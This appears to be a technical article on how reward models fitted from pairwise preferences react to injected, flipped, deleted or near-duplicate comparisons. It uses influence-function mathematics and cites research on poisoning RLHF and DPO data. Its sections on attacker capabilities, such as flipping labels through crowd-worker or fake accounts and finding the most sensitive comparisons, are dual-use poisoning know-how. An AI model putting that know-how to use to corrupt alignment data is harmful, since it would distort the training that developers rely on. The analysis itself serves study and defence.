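# Robustness of reward models fitted from pairwise preferences to injected data

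## What is fitted from pairwise preferences, and how can the data be altered?

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer, so that outputs people like better get higher numbers. To build one, developers show people two outputs at a time, record which one each person prefers, and fit the function to those records by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind the fit in 1952, but it became a routine part of training language models only in the 2020s.

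Anyone who can change the comparison records can change the reward, even without meaning harm. For example, a company that buys a second batch of data also alters the fit. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it is possible to calculate fairly exactly how far the reward moves and how many comparisons it takes to move it. For large neural networks, the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

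### Comparisons and their sources

A pairwise comparison records that an annotator preferred one output to another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) represents it as a triplet of a context, the preferred response and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record contains no score or reason, and it shows only that the annotator preferred that answer to the alternative, not that the answer is correct.

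The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes where pairwise preferences come from. AI companies buy many of them from vendors who manage paid annotators and deliver the data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Others come from users. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked them to choose one, and visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing models, vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. A language model can also judge the answers in place of a person. Some interfaces ask for a graded preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce it to a binary one before training.

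The fitted reward is then used either to rank items, as when votes between pairs of chatbots are turned into a leaderboard, or to train another model to produce outputs that score highly.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from preferences to numbers, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

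The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Maximum likelihood multiplies these probabilities over all the records and looks for the rewards that make the product largest. It is easier to take the negative logarithm and minimise a sum, the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(r) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y_i^+) - r(y_i^-))}\right)$$

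Here $y_i^+$ is the preferred output in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ is the rejected one. A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the preferred output scores 3 higher than the rejected one, but about 3.05 if it scores 3 lower, so correcting the second case can reduce the loss much more.

Suppose there are only two items, and A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The loss is $60\log(1+e^{-d}) + 40\log(1+e^{d})$, where $d = r(A) - r(B)$. Its slope is $100\,\sigma(d) - 60$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.6$. The fitted difference is therefore $\log(60/40) = 0.405$, and the model reproduces the observed win rate exactly.

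With more items, the model can fail to reproduce the data. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons, no three rewards can produce those win rates, and the fit gives all three items the same reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that when real preferences break the model's assumption, the fit tends to the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The fit therefore depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset as well as on which item people preferred in each. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one underlying reward. Liu and colleagues doubt this for data from many people with different expertise and values.

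### Linear rewards and feature differences

Two separate numbers are enough for two items, but a reward model has to score text that no annotator has seen. The simplest way to do this is to describe each output by a vector of features $\phi$ and let the reward be a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot \phi$. The difference between two rewards is then $w \cdot z$, where

$$z = \phi(\text{preferred output}) - \phi(\text{rejected output})$$

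is the feature difference. With the penalty that Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, use, the loss becomes

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot z_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$$

Apart from the last term, this is ordinary logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs. With a linear reward, a comparison affects the fit only through $z$, so two records about different topics have the same effect if their feature differences are equal.

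The features usually come from a language model. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) gives the standard construction, which is to remove the last layer of a pretrained model and use the output of the remaining layers as $\phi$. The reward parameters $w$ are then the weights of a new last layer. According to Liu and colleagues, $w$ has 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model.

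The term $\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$ is a regularisation penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero and guarantees a finite estimate even when every record points the same way. In the two-item example, if A has the single feature value 1 and B has the value 0, then $z$ is $+1$ in sixty records and $-1$ in forty. Setting $\lambda = 1$ lowers the fitted difference only slightly, from 0.405 to 0.389. The same penalty matters less as the dataset grows, because the first part of the loss is a sum over records. With 6,000 wins in 10,000 comparisons, the estimate is again 0.405 to three decimals.

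### What the records leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the reward of both A and B does not change any preference probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, however many there are. They also cannot determine any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, since both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. In the linear case, a feature that counts the words in the prompt has the same value for both outputs, so its entry in $z$ is always zero. The records therefore do not constrain its weight, and the penalty sets that weight to zero.

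When the reward is linear, the loss has a single minimum. Each comparison contributes a term $\log(1 + e^{-w \cdot z})$, which is convex in $w$. Its curvature along a unit direction $v$ is $p(1-p)(v \cdot z)^2$, where $p$ is the fitted probability of the recorded preference. This is never negative, and the penalty adds $\lambda$ in every direction. Anyone who fully minimises the loss on the same records therefore gets the same parameters from any starting point, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of altering one record.

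The loss is not convex for neural reward models. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs one score, and developers train the whole model, including the features. A two-parameter example shows how convexity fails. Suppose the reward difference is the product $ab$, so that one comparison has loss $\log(1 + e^{-ab})$. The loss is 0.313 at both $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$, but 0.693 at their midpoint, $a = b = 0$, which is impossible for a convex function.

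Two training runs on identical data may return different rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, note that for neural networks the random starting point significantly affects how well an attack works. It also makes the attack's effect harder to measure, since some of the difference between a clean run and an altered run may not come from the alteration. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, accordingly treat fixed features and trained features as separate cases. The exact results for linear rewards carry over directly only when the features are fixed.

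### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model with the likelihood above and then trains a language model, the policy, to produce outputs with high reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy's starting point. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

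Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, solves the same formula for the reward. Any policy $\pi$ implies a reward equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in every comparison. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

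Altered comparisons therefore affect both methods through the same likelihood. For the log-linear policies that Nika and colleagues study, the implied reward difference is again linear in $z$ up to a constant, and the DPO loss is convex too. Their DPO penalty pulls the parameters towards those of the reference model instead of towards zero.

### Four changes to the data

Injection adds comparisons without changing the existing ones. One injected vote for B turns the 60–40 record into 60–41. The attacker can choose the outputs as well as the verdict, and so has some control over $z$. Nika and colleagues assume complete control: for any vector, their attacker can find a pair of outputs with that feature difference. This is a strong assumption for real text, because the attacker has to find actual answers whose features differ by exactly that vector. Repeating an existing comparison is also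 injection, with a $z$ already in the dataset.

A label flip reverses the recorded preference in an existing comparison, replacing $z$ with $-z$. One flip turns a 60–40 split into 59–41, and the total stays at 100. Wu and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to change the outputs, because the survey's designer fixes them in advance, whereas the verdicts come from people who may be anonymous. An attacker could sign up as a crowd worker, pay existing annotators or open fake accounts. Screening is difficult because preferences have no correct answers to check against, and a planted verdict can look like an unusual taste. Kusaka and colleagues call the annotator who can only change labels arguably the most realistic threat. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adds that an attacker who flips labels does not need to inject many new pairs. Injection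 is still possible where anyone may submit votes, as on a public ranking site.

Deletion removes comparisons, so dropping one vote for A changes a 60–40 split to 59–40. This happens routinely without an adversary. Lambert reports that buyers of preference data expect to discard a larger share of early batches because of quality problems.

The remaining way to alter the data is to add near-duplicates of an output, such as light paraphrases, and collect honest verdicts on them. This is a kind of injection, though no record has to be wrong. It adds many terms with almost the same $z$ to the loss. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that a robust method should give a near-copy nearly the same reward as its original, and that adding the copy should barely change the rewards of the outputs already present. Standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet that requirement. In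 an experiment in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), adding approximate clones changed the topic with the highest learned reward from romance to art.

### Three measures of damage

The most direct measure is the parameter shift, the distance between the parameters fitted before and after the change. It is convenient for mathematical analysis and for describing an attacker who wants the fit to return a particular vector, called the target parameter. But the same shift can reverse the order of two items in one case and not in another. A shift of 0.05 towards B puts B ahead of A if A's record against B is 51–49, where the fitted difference is 0.04, but leaves A well ahead if the record is 60–40.

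Attackers often care more about how the fitted reward orders outcomes than about the reward values themselves. Wu and colleagues study attackers who try to promote or demote a chosen outcome, and they score an attack by how many other outcomes the chosen one matches or beats under the fitted reward. This score depends only on order, so doubling every reward leaves it unchanged.

Doubling the reward difference does change the policy, though. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, a reward difference of 0.405 leads the best policy to produce A 60% of the time, and doubling the difference raises this to 69%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the original difference already leads it to produce A about 98% of the time, so under a weak penalty even a modest reward difference can make the policy strongly favour one output. With no penalty, the best policy always picks the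 top-scoring output, so changing the rewards affects it only if a different output becomes top-scoring.

Nika and colleagues measure damage in the resulting policy, as the total difference between its probabilities and those of a policy the attacker wants. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same policy, so Kusaka and colleagues let their attacker aim for any of these equivalent rewards and choose the one that requires the least change to the data.

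## How far does one added comparison move the estimate?

In the 60–40 example, one extra win for B lowers the fitted difference from $\log(60/40) = 0.4055$ to $\log(60/41) = 0.3808$. A two-item model is easy to refit, but refitting a model with thousands of reward parameters for every possible added comparison is slow, so statisticians predict the new estimate from the old one using the first and second derivatives of the loss. For a linear reward, the prediction for a single comparison is usually very accurate. It is less accurate when many comparisons are added together, and for neural reward models it is often unclear what the prediction corresponds to.

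### The gradient and the Hessian

Write $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$ for the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. One comparison contributes $-\log p$ to the loss. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(t)$ is $-(1 - \sigma(t))$, and $t = w \cdot z$ changes with $w$ at rate $z$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = -(1-p)\,z$$

The factor $1-p$ is the residual, the probability the model assigned to the opposite of the annotator's choice. Adding a comparison pushes the parameters in the direction $z$, and the push is stronger when the residual is larger. If the model assigned the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, the residual is only 0.05.

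At the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat{w}$, the comparisons' contributions to the log-likelihood gradient sum to the gradient of the penalty, so $\sum_i (1-p_i) z_i = \lambda \hat{w}$. In the two-item example without a penalty, A's 60 wins each have a residual $1-p_i$ of 0.4 and B's 40 wins each have a residual of 0.6, so each side contributes a total of 24 in opposite directions and the two cancel.

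How far a given push moves the estimate depends on the curvature of the loss. Since $p$ changes with $w$ at rate $p(1-p)z$, differentiating the gradient again and adding up the records gives the Hessian:

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top + \lambda I$$

Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison replaces $z$ with $-z$, which leaves $zz^\top$ unchanged. $H$ therefore depends directly on which pairs people compared, but depends on who won only through the fitted probabilities. In the two-item example, each record contributes $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, and $H$ is 24.

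### The first-order shift

Suppose the new comparison enters the loss with a small weight $\varepsilon$. The new estimate has to satisfy

$$\nabla L(w) - \varepsilon(1-p)\,z = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = (1-p)z$, and therefore

$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1} z\,(1-p)$$

This derivative is the comparison's influence on the parameters. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ extrapolates it to one full added comparison. For an extra B win, $z = -1$ and the residual is 0.6, so the predicted shift is $-0.6/24 = -0.0250$. The exact shift is $-0.0247$.

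By the chain rule, the added comparison changes the reward difference between any two outputs by about $q^\top H^{-1} z\,(1-p)$, where $q$ is the difference between their feature vectors. It can therefore change the order of outputs that no annotator has seen.

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. Louis Jaeckel described a version called the "infinitesimal jackknife" in 1972, and Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on influence curves is the usual reference. R. Dennis Cook and others then used it to check regressions, often on very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. It averages the loss over $n$ records instead of summing it, so a full record has weight $1/n$, but the resulting shift is the same.

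Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as the "resistance" of the other training points. They tested the effect of omitting the residual or the inverse Hessian from the formula, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the residual, the formula overstated the influence of many training images. Omitting the inverse Hessian made every training image with the same label as the test image appear to help the prediction, although many harmed it.

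### The leverage correction

The first-order formula holds the Hessian fixed, but the new comparison adds curvature of its own. A single Newton step takes this into account. It treats the enlarged loss as a quadratic around the old estimate and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. The old gradient is zero at $\hat{w}$, so the step $\Delta$ solves

$$\left(H + p(1-p)\,zz^\top\right)\Delta = (1-p)\,z$$

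Trying a solution of the form $\Delta = a\,H^{-1}z$ turns the left-hand side into $a\,(1 + p(1-p)h)\,z$, where $h = z^\top H^{-1} z$ is the leverage. Solving for $a$ gives

$$\Delta = \frac{H^{-1} z\,(1-p)}{1 + p(1-p)\,h}$$

In the example, $h = 1/24$, so the denominator is 1.01 and the predicted shift becomes $-0.02475$, compared with an exact value of $-0.02469$. The small remaining error arises because $p(1-p)$ changes as the estimate moves.

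A 1% correction hardly matters, but the correction is larger when there are many features. The values of $p(1-p)h$ for the existing records add up to at most the number of parameters. If a last layer with 4,096 weights is fitted to 15,000 comparisons, the average value per comparison could therefore be as high as 0.27. Adding a second copy of a record with that value would move the estimate about 21% less than influence predicts.

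Most published tests remove points rather than add them, which shrinks the Hessian and changes the sign of the correction. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide the influence of a removed point by $1 - p(1-p)h$, though they include the factor $p(1-p)$ in their definition of leverage. They fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, and refitted. Plain influence typically predicted too small a change, while the corrected version matched the refits closely. The two agreed when there were many more training points than features. On an image dataset with 1,800 training points and 2,048 features, plain influence became accurate only under strong regularisation.

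One of their experiments is close to an injection. They added a mislabelled image to the training set, for example a car labelled as a truck, and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. Plain influence tended to underestimate the effect here too.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse how fast the errors shrink for logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ records. When one random record is removed, the Newton step has an error of order $d/n^2$ and the influence function has an error of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the advantage of the Newton step grows like $\sqrt{d}$. The proof assumes that $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. For a reward with 4,096 weights, that would require far more than 16 million comparisons, but Rubinstein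 and Hopkins expect similar rates for random removals outside that range.

### Surprising labels and extreme feature differences

The residual never exceeds 1, and it is 0.5 on an evenly matched pair, so even the most surprising verdict pushes the estimate at most twice as hard as a verdict on an evenly matched pair with the same $z$. In this sense logistic regression is fairly robust to strange labels, whereas in least-squares regression the push from an outlying label grows in proportion to how far off the label is.

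However, the model does not limit $z$. Suppose the reward in the two-item example has a single feature, and someone adds one comparison that favours the output with less of that feature. The table shows how far the weight falls from its starting value of 0.405 for different sizes of feature difference.

| Feature difference of the added comparison | Influence | With leverage correction | Exact refit |
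|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0250 | 0.0248 | 0.0247 |
| −5 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| −20 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.405 |
| −100 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 0.427 |

A single comparison with a feature difference of −20 brings the weight to exactly zero, as would twenty ordinary wins for B. At a weight of zero every residual is 0.5, so one record with $z = -20$ and twenty records with $z = -1$ each contribute a total gradient of magnitude 10.

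In the last row, the weight moves less than the formulas predict. Once it falls slightly below zero, the model already gives the added record a high probability, so the residual becomes small and the record mostly stops pushing the weight down. In this example, one extreme comparison can therefore cancel the effect of a hundred others, but it can't drive the weight arbitrarily far below zero. The leverage correction doesn't account for this because, at the old estimate, the model gives the added verdict a probability close to zero, which makes the curvature $p(1-p)$ close to zero too.

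Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who can choose feature differences freely. The bound on the residual gives much less protection against such an attacker than against one who controls only the verdicts.

### Adding up many influences

Influence is additive, meaning that the predicted effect of a group of comparisons is the sum of the predictions for its members. Twenty extra wins for B are therefore predicted to lower the fitted difference by $20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$. The difference actually falls by 0.405, to zero, because the record becomes 60–60.

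The gap appears because each extra win makes the next one less effective. After $m$ extra wins, the influence of one more is $1/(40+m)$, which falls from $1/40 = 0.025$ at the start to $1/60 = 0.0167$ after twenty extra wins. The residual of a B win drops from 0.6 to 0.5 as the fitted probability of a B win rises, and the Hessian grows from 24 to 30 as data are added. Adding up influences uses the starting values for all twenty wins. Bringing B level takes 20 extra wins, but dividing 0.405 by the starting influence of 0.025 gives only about 16.

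Summing the leverage-corrected shifts barely helps. It gives 0.495, because each correction accounts for the curvature of only one of the twenty new records. A joint Newton step, which adds all twenty to the Hessian first, gives $12/28.8 = 0.417$. In their paper on accuracy, Rubinstein and Hopkins propose an adjustment for removals that takes less computation, multiplying the corrected sum by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ of $n$ records are removed. The corresponding factor for additions would be $100/120$, which turns 0.495 into 0.413. This is close to the joint Newton result partly because all the records contribute the same curvature.

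For removals, summed influence underestimates the change instead. Removing twenty of B's forty wins raises the difference by $\log 2 = 0.693$, while summed influence again predicts 0.5. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of similar training points, each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and refitted a regularised logistic regression without each group. Summed influence usually underestimated the effect, sometimes by a lot, but it ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

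Neither result is guaranteed. Koh and colleagues prove that influence underestimates the effect of removing several copies of one point, up to the error of the Newton step, and they construct counterexamples for more general groups. The twenty B wins are also copies of one point, so the gap may not be the same size for a mixed batch of new comparisons.

The Newton step loses much of its advantage when the removed group is chosen to do the most damage. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that once the number of removed records reaches the number of features, the worst-case errors of both methods grow at the same rate, $k^2/n^2$. For random removals the Newton step remains more accurate, and the difference was substantial in their experiments with 65,536 synthetic records and with film reviews.

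Refitting a linear model takes little compute, so there is a simple way around the problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses influence only to choose which votes to drop from a Bradley-Terry ranking, then refits exactly without them. Any ranking change it reports is therefore certain, although the search can miss changes that dropping a different set of votes would have caused. Checking about 50,000 comparisons took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

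### Neural reward models

When the features are frozen, everything above applies to the last layer. When developers train the whole network, $z$ gives way to the gradient of the reward difference with respect to all the parameters, $g = \nabla r(y^+) - \nabla r(y^-)$. The gradient of one comparison becomes $-(1-p)g$, so the residual plays the same role as before. But the Hessian of one comparison gains a second term:

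$$p(1-p)\,gg^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right)$$

The second term is zero for a linear reward but can be negative for a network. When it is negative, the total Hessian may have no inverse, or the point where it is computed may not be a minimum. The usual remedy is to drop the second term and add a constant to the diagonal (damping).

The Hessian is also too large to store. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B by adjusting only a small set of added weights. That set still had 42 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists other approaches, including approximating the Hessian, projecting gradients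 to fewer dimensions and following the course of training.

Min and colleagues use an approximation called DataInf, which builds a small matrix from each record's gradient, inverts each matrix with a simple formula, and averages the inverses. The exact calculation averages the matrices first and then inverts the result. In the two-item example with negligible damping, reversing the order changes the predicted shift for one extra B win from 0.025 to 0.029. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, after which computing influence takes seconds. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapt DataInf to reward-model training and DPO by substituting the relevant loss.

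Min and colleagues tested whether their scores could identify deliberately flipped labels, and the scores did so better than the alternatives. This test only requires ranking the records correctly, so a method could do well on it and still be wrong by a large factor about how far the reward would move.

Early evidence on the size of the effect looked encouraging. Koh and Liang tested predicted changes in loss on a small image network that had not converged and whose Hessian had some negative eigenvalues. With damping, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. However, they measured the actual changes by removing each point and continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from a random start.

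That choice turns out to matter a lot. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch between influence and retraining into five parts, and found that three of them account for most of it:

- Retraining from a random start can reach a different minimum, whereas influence describes a small move away from the current one.
- Damping acts like a penalty on leaving the current parameters.
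- With early stopping the gradient isn't zero at the final parameters, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.

The errors from using a linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence quite accurately approximates a different quantity, the change in the network if the record were removed while its other predictions stayed close to their current values. That may reasonably describe what happens when a company briefly continues training an existing reward model on a new batch, but it poorly describes training from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

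More recent tests on language models have had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace behaviour to training data, includes training records with false facts. Models retrained without the ten records ranked most influential for each entity repeated the false facts less often than models retrained without the records picked by simpler baselines. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

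In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three influence approximations ranked the same sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, the size of the model and what it had to learn. These were language models trained on text, so the findings apply only loosely to reward models. They do suggest treating a high influence score as a reason to retrain without the record and measure the change, because the score alone is weak evidence of how far the reward would move.

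## When is the estimate unusually sensitive?

An added comparison shifts the estimate more when the existing data give the loss little curvature in the direction of that comparison. This happens when few existing comparisons differ in that direction, or when their verdicts are so one-sided that the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, one extra vote against the leader lowers the fitted difference by 0.025 in a 60–40 record and by 0.69 in a 9–1 record. Completely one-sided verdicts give no finite estimate, so in a 9–0 record the extra vote moves the difference from infinity to 2.20.

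### Separation

Suppose A has beaten B nine times and never lost. The loss $9\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is A's reward minus B's, keeps falling as $d$ grows, so no finite $d$ minimises it. Adding one win for B lowers the estimate to $\log 9 = 2.20$, and adding a second lowers it to $\log(9/2) = 1.50$. The predicted probability that A wins changes much less, from 100% to 90% and then to 82%, so the damage depends heavily on whether one measures rewards or predicted preferences.

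For more than two items, Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite estimate in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states that for every split of the items into two groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) notes that the condition fails either when nobody compared some group of items with the rest, or when nobody preferred any member of the group to an item outside it.

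For example, suppose A leads B 6–4, C leads D 6–4, and A has beaten C three times without losing. Neither C nor D has beaten A or B. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that the fit then gives A and B a probability of 1 of beating C and D, even in pairs that nobody compared, while the probabilities within each group stay strictly between 0 and 1. Adding one win for C over A lowers the difference between their fitted scores from infinity to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and makes the other three differences between the groups finite.

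The same problem arises when a reward uses features. The data are separable if some direction $v$ satisfies $v \cdot z_i \geq 0$ for every comparison and $v \cdot z_i > 0$ for at least one. Moving the parameters along $v$ then lowers at least one term of the loss and raises none. If no such direction exists, the estimate is finite. Butler and Whelan take the separability condition from Adelin Albert and John Anderson's work on logistic regression, which distinguished complete separation, where every inequality is strict, from quasi-complete separation, where some are equalities.

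Separation is common when there are many features. If the feature differences are linearly independent, some $v$ satisfies $v \cdot z_i = 1$ for all of them, so a last layer with 4,096 weights can usually separate any set of fewer than 4,096 comparisons. Separation can also happen in a large dataset if a rare feature appears only in preferred outputs. Adding one comparison in which an output with that feature loses may then reduce the feature's weight from infinite to modest.

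With individual items, more comparisons per pair make separation less likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that some compared pair has a one-sided record. If ten items are all compared with each other and the best beats the worst 90% of the time, the bound is 46% with 50 comparisons per pair and 0.24% with 100. These figures are pessimistic, because the bound treats every pair as if it were as uneven as the best against the worst, and Ford's condition can hold even when some pairs are one-sided.

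Under separation, the size of a regularised estimate depends largely on the penalty's strength. The table shows the fitted difference with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2$.

| Record | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | infinite | 5.16 | 1.56 |
| 9–1 | 2.20 | 2.17 | 1.24 |
| 9–2 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 0.99 |

The first loss still moves the estimate by about 3 under the weak penalty. The stronger penalty reduces this shift to 0.32, but it also makes the fit understate A's lead, even when the record is 9–2.

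*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) tries a different penalty, which adds a small number of fictitious wins in both directions to every pair that people compared. In an example with four items, where one item had won its only comparison with another, the fitted difference between those two fell from 6.9 to 0.69 as the number of fictitious wins rose from 0.001 to 1, but the order of the four items stayed the same. An earlier method also added fictitious wins to pairs that nobody had compared, and with it the second and third items swapped places when the number rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

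Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Gradient descent from zero on the 9–0 record, with a step size of 0.01, reaches about 2.1 after 100 steps, 4.5 after 1,000 and 6.8 after 10,000. On the 9–1 record it reaches 1.6 after 100 steps and then settles at 2.2. One added loss therefore changes the result by about 0.4 after 100 steps but by 4.6 after 10,000. Butler and Whelan observe that a fitting procedure usually reaches its iteration limit because some estimates are not finite.

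### Sparse coverage

A finite estimate can still move easily. Suppose eleven items form a chain in which each neighbouring pair has 50 wins apiece, and nobody has compared the two ends. One new win for the last item over the first moves the estimated difference between them by 0.18. If those two items had instead been compared only with each other, with 50 wins apiece, the same vote would move it by only 0.02. The chain contains 1,000 comparisons, but the estimated difference between its ends is the sum of ten uncertain differences.

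Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, model this as an electrical network. Each item is a terminal, and each comparison is a wire with conductance $p(1-p)$. Repeated comparisons of one pair act like wires in parallel, and links in a chain like resistors in series. The effective resistance between two items equals the leverage of a new comparison between them. In the example, this resistance is 0.04 for a pair compared directly, with a 50–50 record, and 0.4 for the ends of the chain.

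For a reward with features, the corresponding measure of coverage is the average of $zz^\top$ over the $n$ comparisons, which is the covariance of the feature differences if their mean is zero. Bong and Rinaldo write the comparison graph's Laplacian matrix, which records who was compared with whom, in this form. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of the average matrix is the mean squared feature difference along its eigenvector. Because $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, the curvature in that direction is at most $n\mu/4 + \lambda$. With 10,000 comparisons and no penalty, it is at most 2,500 if $\mu = 1$, but only 2.5 if $\mu = 0.001$. By the first-order formula, a new comparison along a unit eigenvector with a residual of 0.5 moves the estimate by at least 0.0002 in the first case and at least 0.2 in the second.

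Good coverage also makes separation unlikely. Bong and Rinaldo prove that if the expected curvature in the weakest direction is at least $2\log N$ for $N$ items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{N}$. For 10,000 items, the required curvature is about 18 and the failure probability is at most 2%. The theorem covers any connected graph and allows win probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which most earlier results excluded.

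Han and colleagues bound the size of the error as well. Let $R_{ij}$ be the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$, $\mu_2$ the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the weighted (unaveraged) Laplacian, and $\kappa$ the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards. If $\kappa$ is bounded and $\mu_2$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$, then with high probability the error in every fitted difference is, up to a constant factor, at most

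$$\sqrt{e^{\kappa} R_{ij} \log N} + \frac{e^{\kappa}(\log N)^2}{\mu_2}$$

The first term is sampling noise, which depends on how well the data connect that pair. The second term accounts for the error left after a single Newton step from the true rewards, and it depends on the weakest connection in the graph. Unlike several earlier results, the bound doesn't require items to have similar numbers of comparisons. It assumes that outcomes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't directly apply to planted comparisons. However, $R_{ij}$ also determines how far one planted comparison moves the difference.

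Even in large datasets, the estimated reward difference between some pairs of items can be far off. In simulations by Han and colleagues, the true rewards spanned a range of about 3. The largest error in any pairwise difference averaged 4.08 with 2,048 items and roughly 34 comparisons per item, and 2.31 with 16,384 items and roughly 96 comparisons per item.

They also built a graph from 124,005 professional tennis matches between 1,076 players, after removing players with fewer than 20 matches. The square root of the effective resistance ranged from 0.095 to 0.638. An added result between the least connected pair would therefore move the fitted difference about 45 times as far as an equally surprising result between the best connected pair.

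Adding comparisons generally makes the estimate harder to move, because each comparison acts like a wire in an electrical network, and adding a wire never raises the resistance between two terminals. However, new verdicts can make the estimate easier to move if they push fitted probabilities towards 0 or 1, because this lowers the conductance of comparisons already in the data.

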